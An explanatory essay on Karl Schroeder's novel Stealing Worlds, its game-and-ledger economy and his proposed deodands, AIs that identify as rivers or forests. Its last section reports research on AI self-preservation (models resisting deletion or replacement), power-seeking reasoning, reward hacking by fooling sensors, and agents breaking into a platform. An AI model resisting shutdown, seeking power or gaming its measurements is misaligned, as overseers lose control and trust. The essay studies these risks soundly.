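# Karl Schroeder's Stealing Worlds: AI-run natural systems, ledgers and games

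## The novel and its economy of games and ledgers

*Stealing Worlds* is a science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Karl Schroeder, which Tor Books published in June 2019. It takes place in the United States around the middle of this century. Automation has taken many jobs, cameras watch nearly every street, and people who have good reason to hide and no money survive by playing elaborate games with their own economy. Late in the book they meet deodands, Schroeder's name for artificial intelligences that each take themselves to be a particular natural system, such as a river or a forest, and act in its interests. Schroeder has also proposed building such AIs in real life.

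Schroeder had published ten novels by 2020 and holds a master's degree from OCAD University in Toronto in strategic foresight, which explores how the future might go so that organisations can prepare for it. The Canadian army commissioned two short novels from him as study and research tools, according to Danaylov (2020) in *Canadian SF Author Karl Schroeder*.

### The plot

This summary reveals the ending. Sura Neelin is a young woman with large debts, no steady work and a talent for burglary. The novelist Cory Doctorow explains in his Boing Boing review, *Karl Schroeder's "Stealing Worlds"* (2019), that debt is dangerous in her America because public ledgers show bounty hunters what people owe and where they are. Her father, an activist doing research in Peru, dies in what looks like an accident, and his friends warn Sura to go underground. She breaks into the family's old house, takes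 a package from behind a wall and becomes "Britt", a false identity her father had prepared for her. A bounty hunter named Jay soon catches her and takes her to the handover point, but he changes his mind and lets her escape, according to Switzer (2020) in *Stealing Worlds*.

She next takes refuge in the larpworlds. A larp is a live action role-playing game, in which people act out characters in person, and a larpworld is a larp laid over real streets, with its own goods, ranks and duties. Players wear mixed-reality glasses, which draw computer images over the real surroundings and hold them in place as the wearer moves, so a parking lot can look like a palace courtyard and a stranger like a duke. In one larpworld, Rivet Couture, the American Revolution never happened, and the players are diplomats, spies and smugglers among Indian and Chinese empires and free African nations.

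Sura's guide is Compass, a woman who spends as much of her life as she can in character and who teaches Sura to fool the cameras. Sura's most lasting role is Countess Vesta, a character from steampunk, the genre that mixes Victorian manners with fantastic machinery. Weimer (2019), in *The Deeper You Go, the Bigger the Worlds Get*, reads the book as a story about building networks of people who help each other. Sura and the friends she makes as the Countess come to depend on each other, both in the game and outside it.

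Sura finds the Frame, a deeper layer of games that lies behind the larpworlds and has independent economies. She learns that the games' makers want to turn cooperating and sharing out resources into play, and that whether the plan succeeds or goes bad depends on her. She then bargains with the deodands, which brings her back to the reason for her father's murder. The ordinary world economy collapses, leaving only the game economy working. By the end, everyone has healthcare, employment is high and climate change is reversing.

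### Tagged things and automatic contracts

The games run on a distributed ledger, or blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep jointly. Each computer checks new entries against common rules, so no single owner can alter the record. Bitcoin is the best-known use, and the novel's players have a currency called Notchcoin. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that carries out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met, for instance by releasing a payment once a delivery is recorded. Smart contracts can also hold an organisation's funds and apply its rules, which makes it a decentralized autonomous corporation, or DAC (now more often called a DAO, for "organization"). Some of the novel's automated corporations make money by betting against polluters.

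Software of this kind can own a house or appear in court only if the law treats it as a legal person, meaning any entity, human or not, that can legally own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An ordinary company is a legal person, and Schroeder's proposal depends on rivers and forests being legal persons too.

A system of tags connects the ledger to physical objects. The novelist David Walton, reviewing the book in New York Journal of Books' *Stealing Worlds* (2019), treats the novel's example of a crumpled Coke can as central. A player scans the can, and the system gives it a unique key that nobody can copy. In a game the can may now look like a wallet or a pinwheel, but the key still points to that one can. If another player puts cryptocurrency into the wallet, a player needs the can to get the money out, so a piece of litter is now worth picking up.

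A unique ledger entry like this is a non-fungible token, or NFT. In *Magic Beans*, Rao lists several things such a token could give its holder, including the right to do something with an object. A factory worker's glasses might show notes on the machines only to someone with the right token, much as a badge opens a door. Schroeder extends the principle to the goods of a whole city. Objects send messages to the players around them and steer themselves towards whoever can make best use of them. Doctorow describes the effect as continuously solving the problem of allocation without a market.

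### The courier's briefcase

Schroeder has used a courier system from the novel to explain, step by step, how a quest can do economic work. He was speaking on stage with Matt Devost, head of the research firm OODA, at the firm's 2022 conference. OODA Loop published the transcript as *Matt Devost and Karl Schroeder Discuss The Future of Exponential Innovation* (2023).

A player about to go downtown opens a phone app and asks whether there is anything to do on the way. The app names a package and a location, where the player finds an opaque white briefcase locked to a bike rack. When the player taps "I might take this", a current turns the case's plastic transparent, showing the contents. The app gives an address and the bike lock opens. On delivery, the case unlocks for the recipient and the player earns points.

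A player carrying a briefcase across the city may, in the game, be a count carrying a diplomatic pouch. Delivering it earns the player prestige and a higher rank.

The hardware reduces the need for trust between strangers. The transparent case lets the courier see the contents, and the lock assures the recipient that the courier hasn't gone through them. Devost thought at once of the thriller writer Daniel Suarez and a crowd of strangers collecting the parts of a bomb. A clear briefcase would offer little protection in that situation, because each courier would see only one harmless-looking part.

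Schroeder said that a design team he worked with had built the system, which shows that the mechanism can work. It is still unclear how many people would carry parcels week after week for rank alone. His larger argument depends on a great many people doing so, because he next extends the method to other tasks around the city, multiplies by a million, and calls the result a new kind of economy.

### Trust, incentives and money

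The briefcase is an example of what people can do when they do not trust one another. Schroeder told Devost that incentives still work where trust has failed, so a game that supplies them can get things done that used to require trust. He called it unfortunate if people have to resort to this, because trust is always the better option. In this sense, the larpworlds are a way to repair a damaged society.

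Schroeder thinks of ledgers in the same terms. He calls blockchain "a social technology". The presidency of the United States, unlike a proton, exists because people agree that somebody holds the office, and a bitcoin exists because a network of computers reaches a comparable agreement. He argued that money in general is a shared fiction of this sort in the first half of the conversation, which OODA Loop's *Science Fiction Writer and Futurist Karl Schroeder on Digital Self-Sovereignty* (2023) reproduces. Money is also a crude tool. For thousands of years people had only very simple ways to allocate resources, but computer networks now use far more sophisticated ones, and Schroeder expects people to adopt these for exchanging services. People who own nothing could then invent a world in which they do own things, and play it as a game until it works. In the novel, the players rebuild Detroit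 this way, first imagining the city they want and then turning the work into a game.

One of Schroeder's characters offers Wikipedia as a precedent, arguing that self-interested people built it for nothing because it was a form of play and they could not imagine getting paid. Wikipedia is a good example of unpaid work on a huge scale, but it differs from the novel's deliveries because somebody has to carry each briefcase, while copying an encyclopedia article takes almost no work.

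The argument has a bigger gap. If money is a convention, people can start another one, but landlords and grocers won't necessarily accept it. The plot avoids this problem by having the old economy collapse, so no one who could still use dollars has to be persuaded to switch to the game economy.

Schroeder had already imagined a community outgrowing the institutions above it in "Degrees of Freedom", a story in the 2014 anthology *Hieroglyph*. In the story, the Haida, an Indigenous people of the Pacific Northwest coast, want to break away from Canada. They adopt new tools for governing themselves, which work so well that the provincial and federal governments no longer have a purpose there. One of the story's inventions is wegetit, a website where people who argue about a word such as "liberal" first have to say what they mean by it. Schroeder (2020) reported in *Hieroglyph* that a group of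 programmers, Queerious Labs, later built a bare-bones version. According to van Rijmenam in *Downloading Tomorrow*, Schroeder has since called governance the "killer app" of the next generation and said that nobody has solved it yet.

### False entries, NFTs and surveillance

A ledger can guarantee its own records, but its computers cannot check whether what people enter about the physical world is true. Programmers call this the oracle problem, an "oracle" being any person, sensor or database that supplies outside facts. If somebody crushes the Coke can, or passes off another can as the original, the ledger will still show a valid entry.

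Schroeder built his story *Eminence*, published in Lightspeed, around this kind of failure. In it, Indigenous nations in British Columbia issue a currency, Gwaiicoin, backed by the measured value of their living land. They model it on the potlatch, the gift-giving ceremony of the region's peoples. When a rich person's wallet fills up, the system takes some of the money and distributes it at random among the other wallets, and the giver gains "eminence", a permanent record of what each person has contributed. People who buy goods with Gwaiicoin become their stewards instead of their owners. The system depends on each person having just one wallet, so the programmers tie wallets to Canada's Social Insurance Numbers. Then, without having to tamper with the ledger, an attacker breaks into the government's database, invents about a million citizens and gives them wallets to collect the redistributed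 money.

In an interview with Tristan Markwell, a fellow newsletter writer, Schroeder answered the oracle problem by giving up on a single official digital reality. Several linked descriptions of the world would coexist, and institutions in which many people hold a share would look after the things described. For these institutions he draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who showed that fishers, herders and farmers often manage a shared resource well under their own rules, without selling it or handing it to the state. The answer is partly persuasive, because a lie is harder to sustain when people with different interests keep separate accounts, and members of Ostrom's communities did watch one another. But those communities were mostly small, and their members expected to deal with each other for years. The answer also relies on people to do the checking, although the ledger was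 supposed to make their honesty less important. Markwell asked whether mathematics and code can ever make up for gaps in the social contract, and the two discussed reputation as a partial solution.

NFTs became a speculative craze soon after the book came out. In January 2022, Willison (2022) quoted a description of the whole business as a multiplayer game of currency speculation, with cartoon monkeys standing in for art. Danaylov had interviewed Schroeder in early 2020, before the craze began. By the time Schroeder spoke to Markwell, he was dismayed that he had written about the promise of NFTs just before grifters discredited them. Critics also objected that most applications reach a blockchain through a handful of companies, so users still end up trusting firms, a point that appears in *NFTs and Web3* (Squires, 2022).

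Schroeder replies that other technologies could do the same job without the drawbacks, and his own later venture partly supports this. Viv Games, which he announced in *VIV GAMES is Live!* along with a Kickstarter campaign, sells items and character costumes inside existing video games and puts part of the revenue into restoring habitats. Satellite monitoring checks whether the vegetation grows back, and players can follow the results. The announcement does not mention a blockchain. The basic idea has been tried before in Ant Forest, a platform that links digital actions to tree planting and has had over 500 million contributors, according to Oxford's Environmental Change Institute. But Viv's players pay with ordinary money, and the scheme is closer to a charity with a good feedback system than to the novel's moneyless exchange.

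Surveillance is the hardest objection to dismiss, because the game economy depends on tracking where things are. Schroeder told Markwell that tagging would probably begin with industrial supply chains. It could then support a "rights economy" in which people lease everything from books to furniture, under the kind of control that publishers now have over e-books and films. Markwell remarked that this was starting to sound like a COVID conspiracy theory. A reader on LibraryThing's *Stealing Worlds* page balked at tracking every bear, and was not persuaded by the book's defense that the government does it anyway. The game designer Raph Koster raises the general problem in *Real Talk about a Real Metaverse* (2026), arguing that shared virtual worlds allow perfect surveillance and that the bodies that set their technical standards bring back central control.

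Schroeder's answer is digital self-sovereignty. The term usually means an identity that no central administrator can grant or revoke, roughly as Fortune's *How to take back our identities in a web3 world* (2022) defines it. Schroeder uses it more broadly because he starts from extended mind theory, the view in cognitive science that people think with the objects and people around them as well as with their brains. If that is right, whoever controls a person's surroundings controls part of who that person is, which makes a virtual world owned by somebody else frightening. Self-sovereignty then includes control over what reaches a person as well as over what information about them leaks out.

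Schroeder offers practical remedies for the leaks. One is Solid, a project of the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, in which people keep their medical and financial records in their own data stores and decide who sees what. Another is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted. In his example, a boy suspected of theft gives the police weeks of encrypted location records from his phone. They can reliably check whether he was at the scene without learning where else he went.

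This would protect people who hold their own keys. It would do less for someone sitting on a leased sofa whose tag reports to the leasing company, and it depends on the network's builders caring about privacy. One reader wrote on the Goodreads page for *Stealing Worlds* in May 2025 that they could not imagine the libertarians behind such a network worrying much about women's shelters. Schroeder himself laughed as he described the hopeful version to Devost, telling him to picture a local Rotary Club with the power of the Stasi, the East German secret police.

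### Reception

Other science fiction writers were enthusiastic. Doctorow, who has known Schroeder since 1986, called the novel the weirdest and most plausible vision of the future he had come across in years. In a *Locus* review that Schroeder (2019) quotes in *Stealing Worlds*, Paul Di Filippo put Schroeder among the few novelists whose books double as "engineer-level blueprints for refashioning the world". Kim Stanley Robinson endorsed the novel for its publisher, Tor Publishing Group.

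Reviewers less invested in the genre's arguments had more trouble with the exposition. Publishers Weekly's *Stealing Worlds* (2019) called the book "dense but enjoyable" and found its explanations sometimes long and confusing. Walton liked the characters and the twists but called the book more a manifesto than a story, with an ending that satisfies only readers who already find its economics credible and its utopia desirable. Walton's criticism seems fair, given how much the new economy benefits from the collapse of the old one.

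Ordinary readers were mostly favorable, with about 63 percent of some 330 Goodreads ratings at four or five stars. Complaints there repeat the critics' objections that the novel has too much blockchain, too many speeches, and characters who serve the ideas. The reader of May 2025 enjoyed it as "a road not taken", a vision of the future that was already out of date.

The deodands drew less comment than the games, though Weimer was an exception. He had met them in Schroeder's earlier fiction and was again charmed by AIs that take on the identity of a landscape, which reminded him of the guardian spirits of places in mythology.

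## How a deodand is meant to work

Schroeder had been developing the deodand for almost twenty years when *Stealing Worlds* appeared. He started with the philosophical question of whether a machine could ever tell people anything about the world that they had not put into the machine themselves, and he added the legal and financial parts later.

### Thalience

Schroeder's novel *Ventus* (2000) takes place on a planet that machines have prepared for human settlers. The planet's designers filled its soil, water and plants with nanotechnology, machines as fine as dust, which were supposed to work out what each thing was. The machines in a tree would conclude that it was a tree, then tell the settlers what it could do for them. *Alien Phenomenology, Object Oriented Ontology, and Ventus* gives the examples of flint, which people could use to make fire, and mint, which they could eat. To do this,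 the machines had to be able to invent their own categories. These categories had no place for the settlers as the settlers saw themselves, and the planet's ruling AIs, the Winds, turned on them.

Schroeder coined the word "thalience" for what he was describing. A manifesto inside the novel, which FoAM's *Thalience* quotes, defines it as "an attempt to give nature a voice without that voice being ours in disguise". If researchers ask a computer what a river needs, its answer may only repeat what they and their colleagues already believed about rivers. A thalient machine would reach its answer through its own interactions with the river, using its own concepts.

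Schroeder suggested building one by automating science. A simple robot would stack blocks, knock them over and form a model of the world from the results. Later robots, able to copy themselves, would spread across the Moon, share their findings and refine their models. They might end up with a physics that had no concept of particles or energy but predicted events as well as human physics does. People would then have good reason to think that the robots were not just repeating human ideas.

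In an interview with Gautham Shenoy for FactorDaily, about seventeen years after he came up with thalience, Schroeder argued that a theory of aerodynamics cannot be merely a human construct, because an aircraft with that theory in its computer can stay in the air when no human is around. This argument is not enough to support thalience. A working autopilot shows that its model fits the air, but engineers chose the terms of the model. Schroeder conceded something close to this when he said that today's space probes simply follow the algorithms people gave them, and he called thalience a thought experiment for now.

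Shenoy also asked whether human bias would return when people chose among the machines' rival models, which Schroeder expects them to do partly on aesthetic or spiritual grounds. Schroeder agreed that thalience comes back to humanity at that point, but he argued that people would by then be choosing among insights that were no longer merely human.

Outside science fiction, the group FoAM used the idea to get artists and engineers to imagine how future AIs might relate to the wider world. FoAM has since observed that the use of these technologies has further concentrated capital and control.

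Schroeder calls a thalient system that acts in the world an actant. In some of his stories, the actants are AIs that think they are watersheds, forests or pods of whales. The word is broader than "deodand", though, and one of his actants identifies with a brick.

A deodand is also less thalient than the theory would suggest. A machine free to invent its own categories might not pick out rivers at all. In one scene in *Ventus*, a man sits by a lake and hears the machines in each wave calling out a separate name. When a wave breaks around a rock, its one voice becomes many. No court could handle plaintiffs that multiply like this. The makers of a deodand decide beforehand that there is a river, where it ends, and that the AI is to be that river. They give up some of nature's independence so that courts and markets have a party they can deal with.

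### The old English deodand

Schroeder took the word "deodand" from *Vibrant Matter*, a book by the philosopher Jane Bennett about the active powers of physical things. In October 2011 he posted a reading list on his website for people who had heard him speak at a conference. He had just read an article in *Nature* by Jan Helge Solbakk, who pointed out that the law has sorted everything into persons and things since Roman times. Organs, sperm and egg cells fit neither category well. Schroeder wanted a third category, and he thought English law had once had one in the deodand. He wrote that a deodand was neither an object nor a person, a little like a shirt that nobody will put on after learning that a murderer wore it during the crime.

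English common law recognised deodands, on and off, from the eleventh century. When a horse, a cart or a haystack killed somebody, a coroner's jury could declare it a deodand, from the Latin *deo dandum*, "to be given to God". The Crown was supposed to sell the thing and spend the money on some pious purpose, but in practice the jury valued it and the owner paid that amount as a fine. If the owner could not pay, the township had to. The custom had largely lapsed by the early nineteenth century, and Parliament abolished it in 1846, after many deaths on the new railways had angered the public.

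In an old deodand case, the jury valued the object, such as an ox-cart, and its owner paid. Schroeder overstates the object's legal status when he describes it as having received personhood so that people could litigate against it, as if the cart were on trial for murder. Some legal writers do think medieval people suspected evil spirits in such objects and treated them as something like a party to the case. American courts still hear cases named after property, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but only to settle who gets the property.

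Schroeder reversed the role of the old deodand, which was a thing that had done harm and so cost its owner money. His deodand is the injured party and can demand money from others.

### From short stories to the Ethereum forum

Schroeder first tried the idea in "Deodand", a story for the second *Metatropolis* audiobook. In the story, natural systems use AI and online legal services to pursue their own interests. He returned to the idea in "The Desire Lines", and he and the novelist Mary Robinette Kowal worked on it for the anthology *Metatropolis: Green Space*.

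In about 2014 he took it to the forum of Ethereum, a blockchain project built around smart contracts. He asked why legal personhood should stop at corporations. Rivers, watersheds, coral reefs and mountain habitats could each have an automated corporation, or DAC, with a charter that defined the goods and services they provide. The attraction was partly political, because environmental protection usually depends on human movements that have ideological enemies. He hoped that natural systems could defend themselves instead, and his slogan was "give the whales the tools to save themselves".

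After a lull in the thread, a forum member who was about to open a shared office in Bali offered free desk space, basic lodging and some hours of help each week to anybody who would build a DAC for an endangered species. The member also suggested a stipend of $1,000 a month and an incubator for deodands. Schroeder replied that such an experiment was possible and probably worth running. He said he knew of nobody seriously thinking about the subject in those terms, although ecologists thought about the underlying questions all the time.

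### The parts

Schroeder later gave a talk at the University of Waterloo to a meetup on the internet of things, the linking of everyday objects to computer networks. In *YouTube talk on Deodands*, he extends the idea to flocks of geese and packs of wolves, and calls each deodand a "rational actor" in the sense of classical economics, one that tries to maximise its own advantage. Together, the talk and the forum proposal describe a machine with sensors, a sense of identity, a motive, a place in the law and a way of handling money.

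The sensors supply all the AI's information about the natural system's condition. For a river, they might measure flow, temperature, oxygen and chemicals in the water. Schroeder asks for monitoring of a creature's behavior and surroundings, but leaves open who would choose the instruments, pay for them and repair them. The choice of instruments matters because an AI without a mercury sensor can't detect mercury. The oracle problem applies here too, since a factory that can tamper with a gauge can hide a river's poor condition.

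Unlike ordinary monitoring software, which only reports that a forest's trees are dying, a deodand would identify as the forest and treat their death as an injury to itself. Schroeder told FactorDaily that the forest is such an AI's "body", and he relied on enaction, the theory in cognitive science that thinking is part of acting in the physical world. On this view, an AI that senses only through a forest and acts only on its behalf would come to have the forest's concerns.

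He does not specify how to produce that state of mind, or how to tell it apart from a goal that programmers had written in. Anyone can now tell a chatbot to speak as a river, but it will draw on what people have written about rivers, which thalience was supposed to avoid.

Self-interest makes a deodand a useful negotiator because it has only one interest and other parties can predict it, whereas a human advocate may have other clients or donors to please. A river's AI might let a farm take extra water in a wet month if the farmer plants trees along the bank. Schroeder notes that economists have since discounted the rational actor as a picture of human beings. A further difficulty is that a river has no obvious quantity to maximise. A company can add up its profits, but more water is good for a river valley only until it floods.

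The AI then needs standing in law. Schroeder could point to several countries that were already giving natural systems rights. In his forum post the DAC represents the river, but it is unclear whether the legal person is the river, the DAC or the AI. If the river is the person, the AI is only its agent, and a court could replace a bad agent much as it replaces a negligent guardian. If the AI is the person, it would keep its rights even if it had misjudged what the river needed.

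In Pluralistic's *Rights for robots* (2026), Doctorow, who reviewed the novel warmly, supports personhood for watersheds because it teaches people empathy for living things. He opposes it for chatbots, which he considers closer to corporations, and he blames corporate personhood for giving owners more power over workers and nature. His objection would apply strongly to an AI that held rights of its own, but much less to one employed by a river.

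Smart contracts would handle the money. A city might agree to pay an upstream forest for every month a river gauge stays below flood level, and the forest's DAC could use the payments to hire a planting crew. But the city gets the flood protection whether it pays or not, and Schroeder does not explain in his forum post why it would start paying for something it has always had for free. The forest would need a credible threat to sue, or a law requiring the city to pay.

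Participants in the forum discussion also considered who would protect a moraine, a ridge of rock and gravel left by a glacier. One replied that its investors would, as with any other DAC, because they would have a stake in it. But investors protect whatever makes their shares valuable, and a moraine may be worth most as gravel. The charter would have to forbid them to sell it off, so the people who write the charter have at least as much influence over the moraine's future as the AI does.

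### What a river wants

Another member of the forum thought the best way to find out what an intelligent animal wants is to ask it, as one would ask a person. Schroeder warned against treating animals as if they were human. He wrote that nobody can literally ask a dolphin or a plant what it wants, but people can observe its behavior and surroundings and work out the conditions in which it would probably thrive.

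Thriving is easier to measure than wanting, but someone still has to decide whose thriving counts. Schroeder's example is a forest with wolves and deer. If a deodand tries to make each individual wolf as happy as possible, it lets the wolves kill all the deer, and then the wolves starve.

Some invented figures show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a forest has 1,000 deer, the herd would grow by 30 percent a year if nothing hunted it, and each wolf eats 20 deer a year. Fifteen wolves eat 300 deer, the same as the yearly increase, so the herd stays at 1,000. Thirty wolves eat 600, so the herd falls to 700 after one year and 310 after two, and in the third year it cannot feed the pack. An AI that measured only how well the wolves were eating would have detected no problem for the first two years.

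Schroeder's solution comes from ecology and from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. Natural systems are nested. A population of mice lives on the forest floor, which is part of a forest, which is part of a watershed. He gives each system "bounded freedom", which means it may act freely until it threatens the larger system around it, because damage to the larger system will eventually harm the smaller one. The wolf pack in the example can hunt freely when it has fifteen wolves, but at thirty it is destroying the herd that the forest depends on for food, so the forest's limit applies.

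This also helps answer what a rational river should maximise. Its AI would try to keep the river within a healthy range, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature, and would have no reason to increase anything without limit. It is less clear how a forest's AI would enforce a limit on wolves, since they can't be bound by contracts or fines. The AI would have to act through people, for instance by paying rangers or going to court over hunting rules.

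Somebody must also set the limits. Schroeder wants them chosen by measuring which ones give the best health at every level and for the whole, and he considers this far from impossible. But the levels can conflict. Fewer deer might mean more young trees, and people can't decide how many deer a young tree is worth from ecological data alone. They would also have to agree on whether a river includes the flood plain where they have built houses, and whether a healthy forest means the forest as it is today or as it was two centuries ago.

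Schroeder admits that drawing these categories and boundaries can never be entirely free of politics. He made the same point in *Ventus*, where natural systems become political, which he regards as far from bad. The admission weakens his original pitch on the forum that deodands could spare nature from human ideological quarrels, because people who now fight over a dam would have strong reasons to fight over the river's charter instead.

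### A worked example: mercury

Schroeder used most of these parts in "The Suicide of Our Troubles", a short story that Slate published on November 28, 2020, according to Author Wars' *The Suicide of Our Troubles*. Schroeder wrote in his announcement, also titled *The Suicide of Our Troubles*, that the story is set in the same city and at the same time as *Stealing Worlds*. The journalist Anna V. Smith (2020) describes the plot in her reply to the story, *What if nature could speak for itself*. AIs that personify natural things hire lawyers and work with activists, and Lake Erie appears. There are also AIs for slag heaps and mercury poisoning, which look for ways to get rid of themselves. Nadine, a lawyer, works out how to make the cleanup profitable.

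The money comes from a large trading scheme in biomass, the total mass of living things. Smith compares it to carbon trading, in which companies can earn credits for cutting or removing emissions and sell them to others that need them. A biomass scheme would presumably issue credits for an increase in living matter. Mercury poisons fish and the animals that eat them, so a contaminated lake supports less life than it could, and the scheme puts a price on the difference.

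Suppose removing the mercury from a lake costs $2 million, and the recovering fish and marshes would then earn $300,000 a year in credits. The cleanup would pay for itself in just under seven years. An AI that represents the mercury could offer those future credits to a lender, hire a dredging company with the loan, and retain a lawyer to obtain the permits. Smart contracts could release the dredgers' pay as sensors recorded the mercury leaving the lake. The mercury was a liability that its owners had every reason to ignore, but the lender, the dredgers and the lawyer could all make money from its removal without needing to care about the lake.

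The mercury's AI also exposes a gap in Schroeder's definition, because telling an AI what it is does not determine what it will want. He told FactorDaily that an AI which thinks it is a brick will want only to go on being a brick. By the same logic, an AI that thinks it is mercury should want to stay where it is. The one in the story wants to be gone, so its goal must come from its designers or the credits rather than from its identity.

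Mercury is a chemical element, so dredging can move it but cannot destroy it. If the scheme counted only the living matter in one lake, it would pay the dredgers the same even if they dumped the mercury in the next valley. Bounded freedom is supposed to prevent this, because the watershed that contains both valleys would have its own AI and limits. Companies would also have to pay for polluting. Otherwise, a company could spill mercury for free and then collect its share of the credits for cleaning it up.

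## Would an AI that thinks it is a river be safe?

Schroeder offers deodands as both a safer kind of AI and a way to protect nature. At the 2022 conference, he called them an alternative to the "Killer Robot" vision of AI and said their interests "align pretty closely with ours", according to OODA Loop's transcript. He bases this on his view of what intelligence is, and he thinks his reasons hold for an AI of any ability.

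### The Mighty Brick

In the FactorDaily interview, Shenoy asked about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings that AI could endanger humanity. Schroeder replied that people fear a rampaging AI because they misunderstand intelligence. They imagine a brain in a box that reaches out and moves things around like a chess master. In his view, thinking is spread through bodies, institutions and tools, so an AI would depend on them too. Its intelligence would always be about something, and he argues that only that thing can be an ally or a threat.

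Schroeder's extreme case is the Mighty Brick, an AI character in his novel *Ashes of Candesce* (2012) that believes it is one particular brick lying on a floor. It protects the brick fiercely and does nothing else, because its only ambition is to be a brick. Schroeder says it would still act like a brick even if it had godlike intelligence.

Schroeder agrees with people who worry about AI that intelligence alone would not make an AI want to rule the world. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. The Mighty Brick is a good example, since it has an enormous mind and a trivial goal. Schroeder and Bostrom disagree about what a very intelligent AI might do to achieve such a goal.

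### Drastic means for a modest goal

Bostrom's other thesis is instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stop people from doing that. Other candidates include resources, information and keeping one's options open, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats most of them as forms of power.

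To apply this to a brick, using invented figures, suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in any year, which gives it about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the AI buys the building and locks the door, the yearly risk might fall to 1 in 10,000, raising the brick's chance to 90 percent. If the AI takes control of the city so that nobody can demolish the building, the risk might fall to 1 in 100,000, raising the chance to 99 percent. Each step helps the brick, and an AI that cares about nothing else has no reason to consider the harm to the city's inhabitants. Because the risk never reaches zero, the AI always has a reason to go further.

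Tarsney tested this reasoning mathematically by asking what an ideally rational agent would do if its goals were random. He found some truth in the claim that such an agent would seek power. But an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals often can't say which option gives it more power, because money might suit one goal and legal rights another. The prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That condition fits a godlike brick much better than a river's AI with a small budget and a part-time lawyer.

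Schroeder could find a good reply in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by another philosopher, Thorstad (2026). Thorstad points out that an agent may not pursue power even when it would be useful, and that an agent may pursue some power without disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI with several values might hold back for similar reasons.

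This reply doesn't help the Mighty Brick, which values only one thing. It would help a deodand whose designers gave it other values, but Schroeder wants deodands to be single-minded because that makes them predictable in negotiations. A deodand that aimed for a healthy range instead of a maximum, as his nested systems would, would have no urge to make its river ever larger, but it would still have a reason to control every dam and farm that could push the river out of that range. Designers would have to add respect for people and the law separately, since it does not follow from being a river.

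The distributed intelligence he describes gives some protection, because a river's AI needs rangers, lawyers and banks to get anything done, and they can refuse. But an AI that depends on people has a motive to gain influence over them, and software agents can already do a good deal without asking anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions groups of agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over a public wiki, although their shared goal was only to solve a security task.

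### Identity and sensor readings

Schroeder's plan also requires a deodand to care about the river itself. Engineers would have to make it identify with the river, then make sure it did not identify with the sensor readings instead.

The first step looks more feasible than it did when he wrote the novel. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of each of five AI models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. One version identified with its weights, the file of numbers that determines how a model behaves, and another with a single running process. The others identified with their whole family of models, their goal or their preferences. The training text contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

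Hao and Ho then described plans to delete or replace each of these things and asked the models to approve or reject them. The versions that identified with their weights rejected deleting the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Most versions did not become more defensive in general, and resistance to losing things a version did not identify with fell in 14 of 20 comparisons.

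This is the best evidence so far for Schroeder's view that what an AI thinks it is affects what it protects. Some results are reassuring. When an identical copy would take over, versions that identified with something that can exist in several places, such as their weights or their goal, approved their own shutdown in 74 to 95 percent of answers, compared with 47 percent for the original models. An AI that thinks it is a river might likewise let its operators switch it off, because the river would still be there.

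But approval among those versions dropped to between 13 and 52 percent when the replacement was an unrelated system. A river's AI might therefore resist if a government wanted to replace it with one that had a different idea of the river. Hao and Ho also let the models choose how to train a more capable successor. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 percent of answers, compared with 4 percent for the original models. The models made all these choices in imaginary situations, and none of them learned to identify with something outside the computer, as a deodand would have to.

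A deodand knows its river only through instruments, which makes the second step harder. Thorstad recalls a 2017 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomato plants in view. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. A river's AI whose success depended on an oxygen probe could do something similar by running an air pump beside the probe while fish suffocated downstream. It might sincerely describe itself as the river, but if its training had always equated the river's health with the readings, it would treat the higher readings from the pump as an improvement in the river's health.

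Thorstad thinks such failures occur mostly in simple systems with crude goals. He asked GPT-4o, an older chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. A chatbot would presumably also know that an air pump beside a probe doesn't help the fish. But an AI can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish. Paliskara and colleagues found that teams of Claude Opus 5 agents arranging group meals and trips made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58 percent of runs. The same model would presumably call making such claims wrong if asked.

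A more practical defense would be to have several independent groups measure the river with different instruments, and to send people to look at it. An AI can fool one probe more easily than it can fool a dozen probes and human observers. Schroeder's answer to the oracle problem, which uses several linked descriptions of the world, already suggests this approach.

### Many deodands and one water supply

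Millions of deodands appear in *Stealing Worlds*. Even if each were harmless on its own, they would compete for the same water, land and money. Schroeder expects them to resolve this competition by making deals, each acting in its own interest.

Paliskara and colleagues studied a similar arrangement with office work instead of rivers. They built 77 scenarios where several people need the same limited resource. In one, four researchers have 92 computing jobs that need 288 million tokens, the units of text that AI models process, but their shared budget is only 100 million. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, acted for everybody, while in others each person had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for two of the five models, as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

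| Shared resource | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 64 |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 32 |
| Queue for releasing software | Claude Opus 5 | 81 | 92 |
| Queue for releasing software | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

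The remaining scenarios involved group meals and trips in which one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents. When agents sharing the computing budget could not exchange messages, they reached 7 percent of the best outcome with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.
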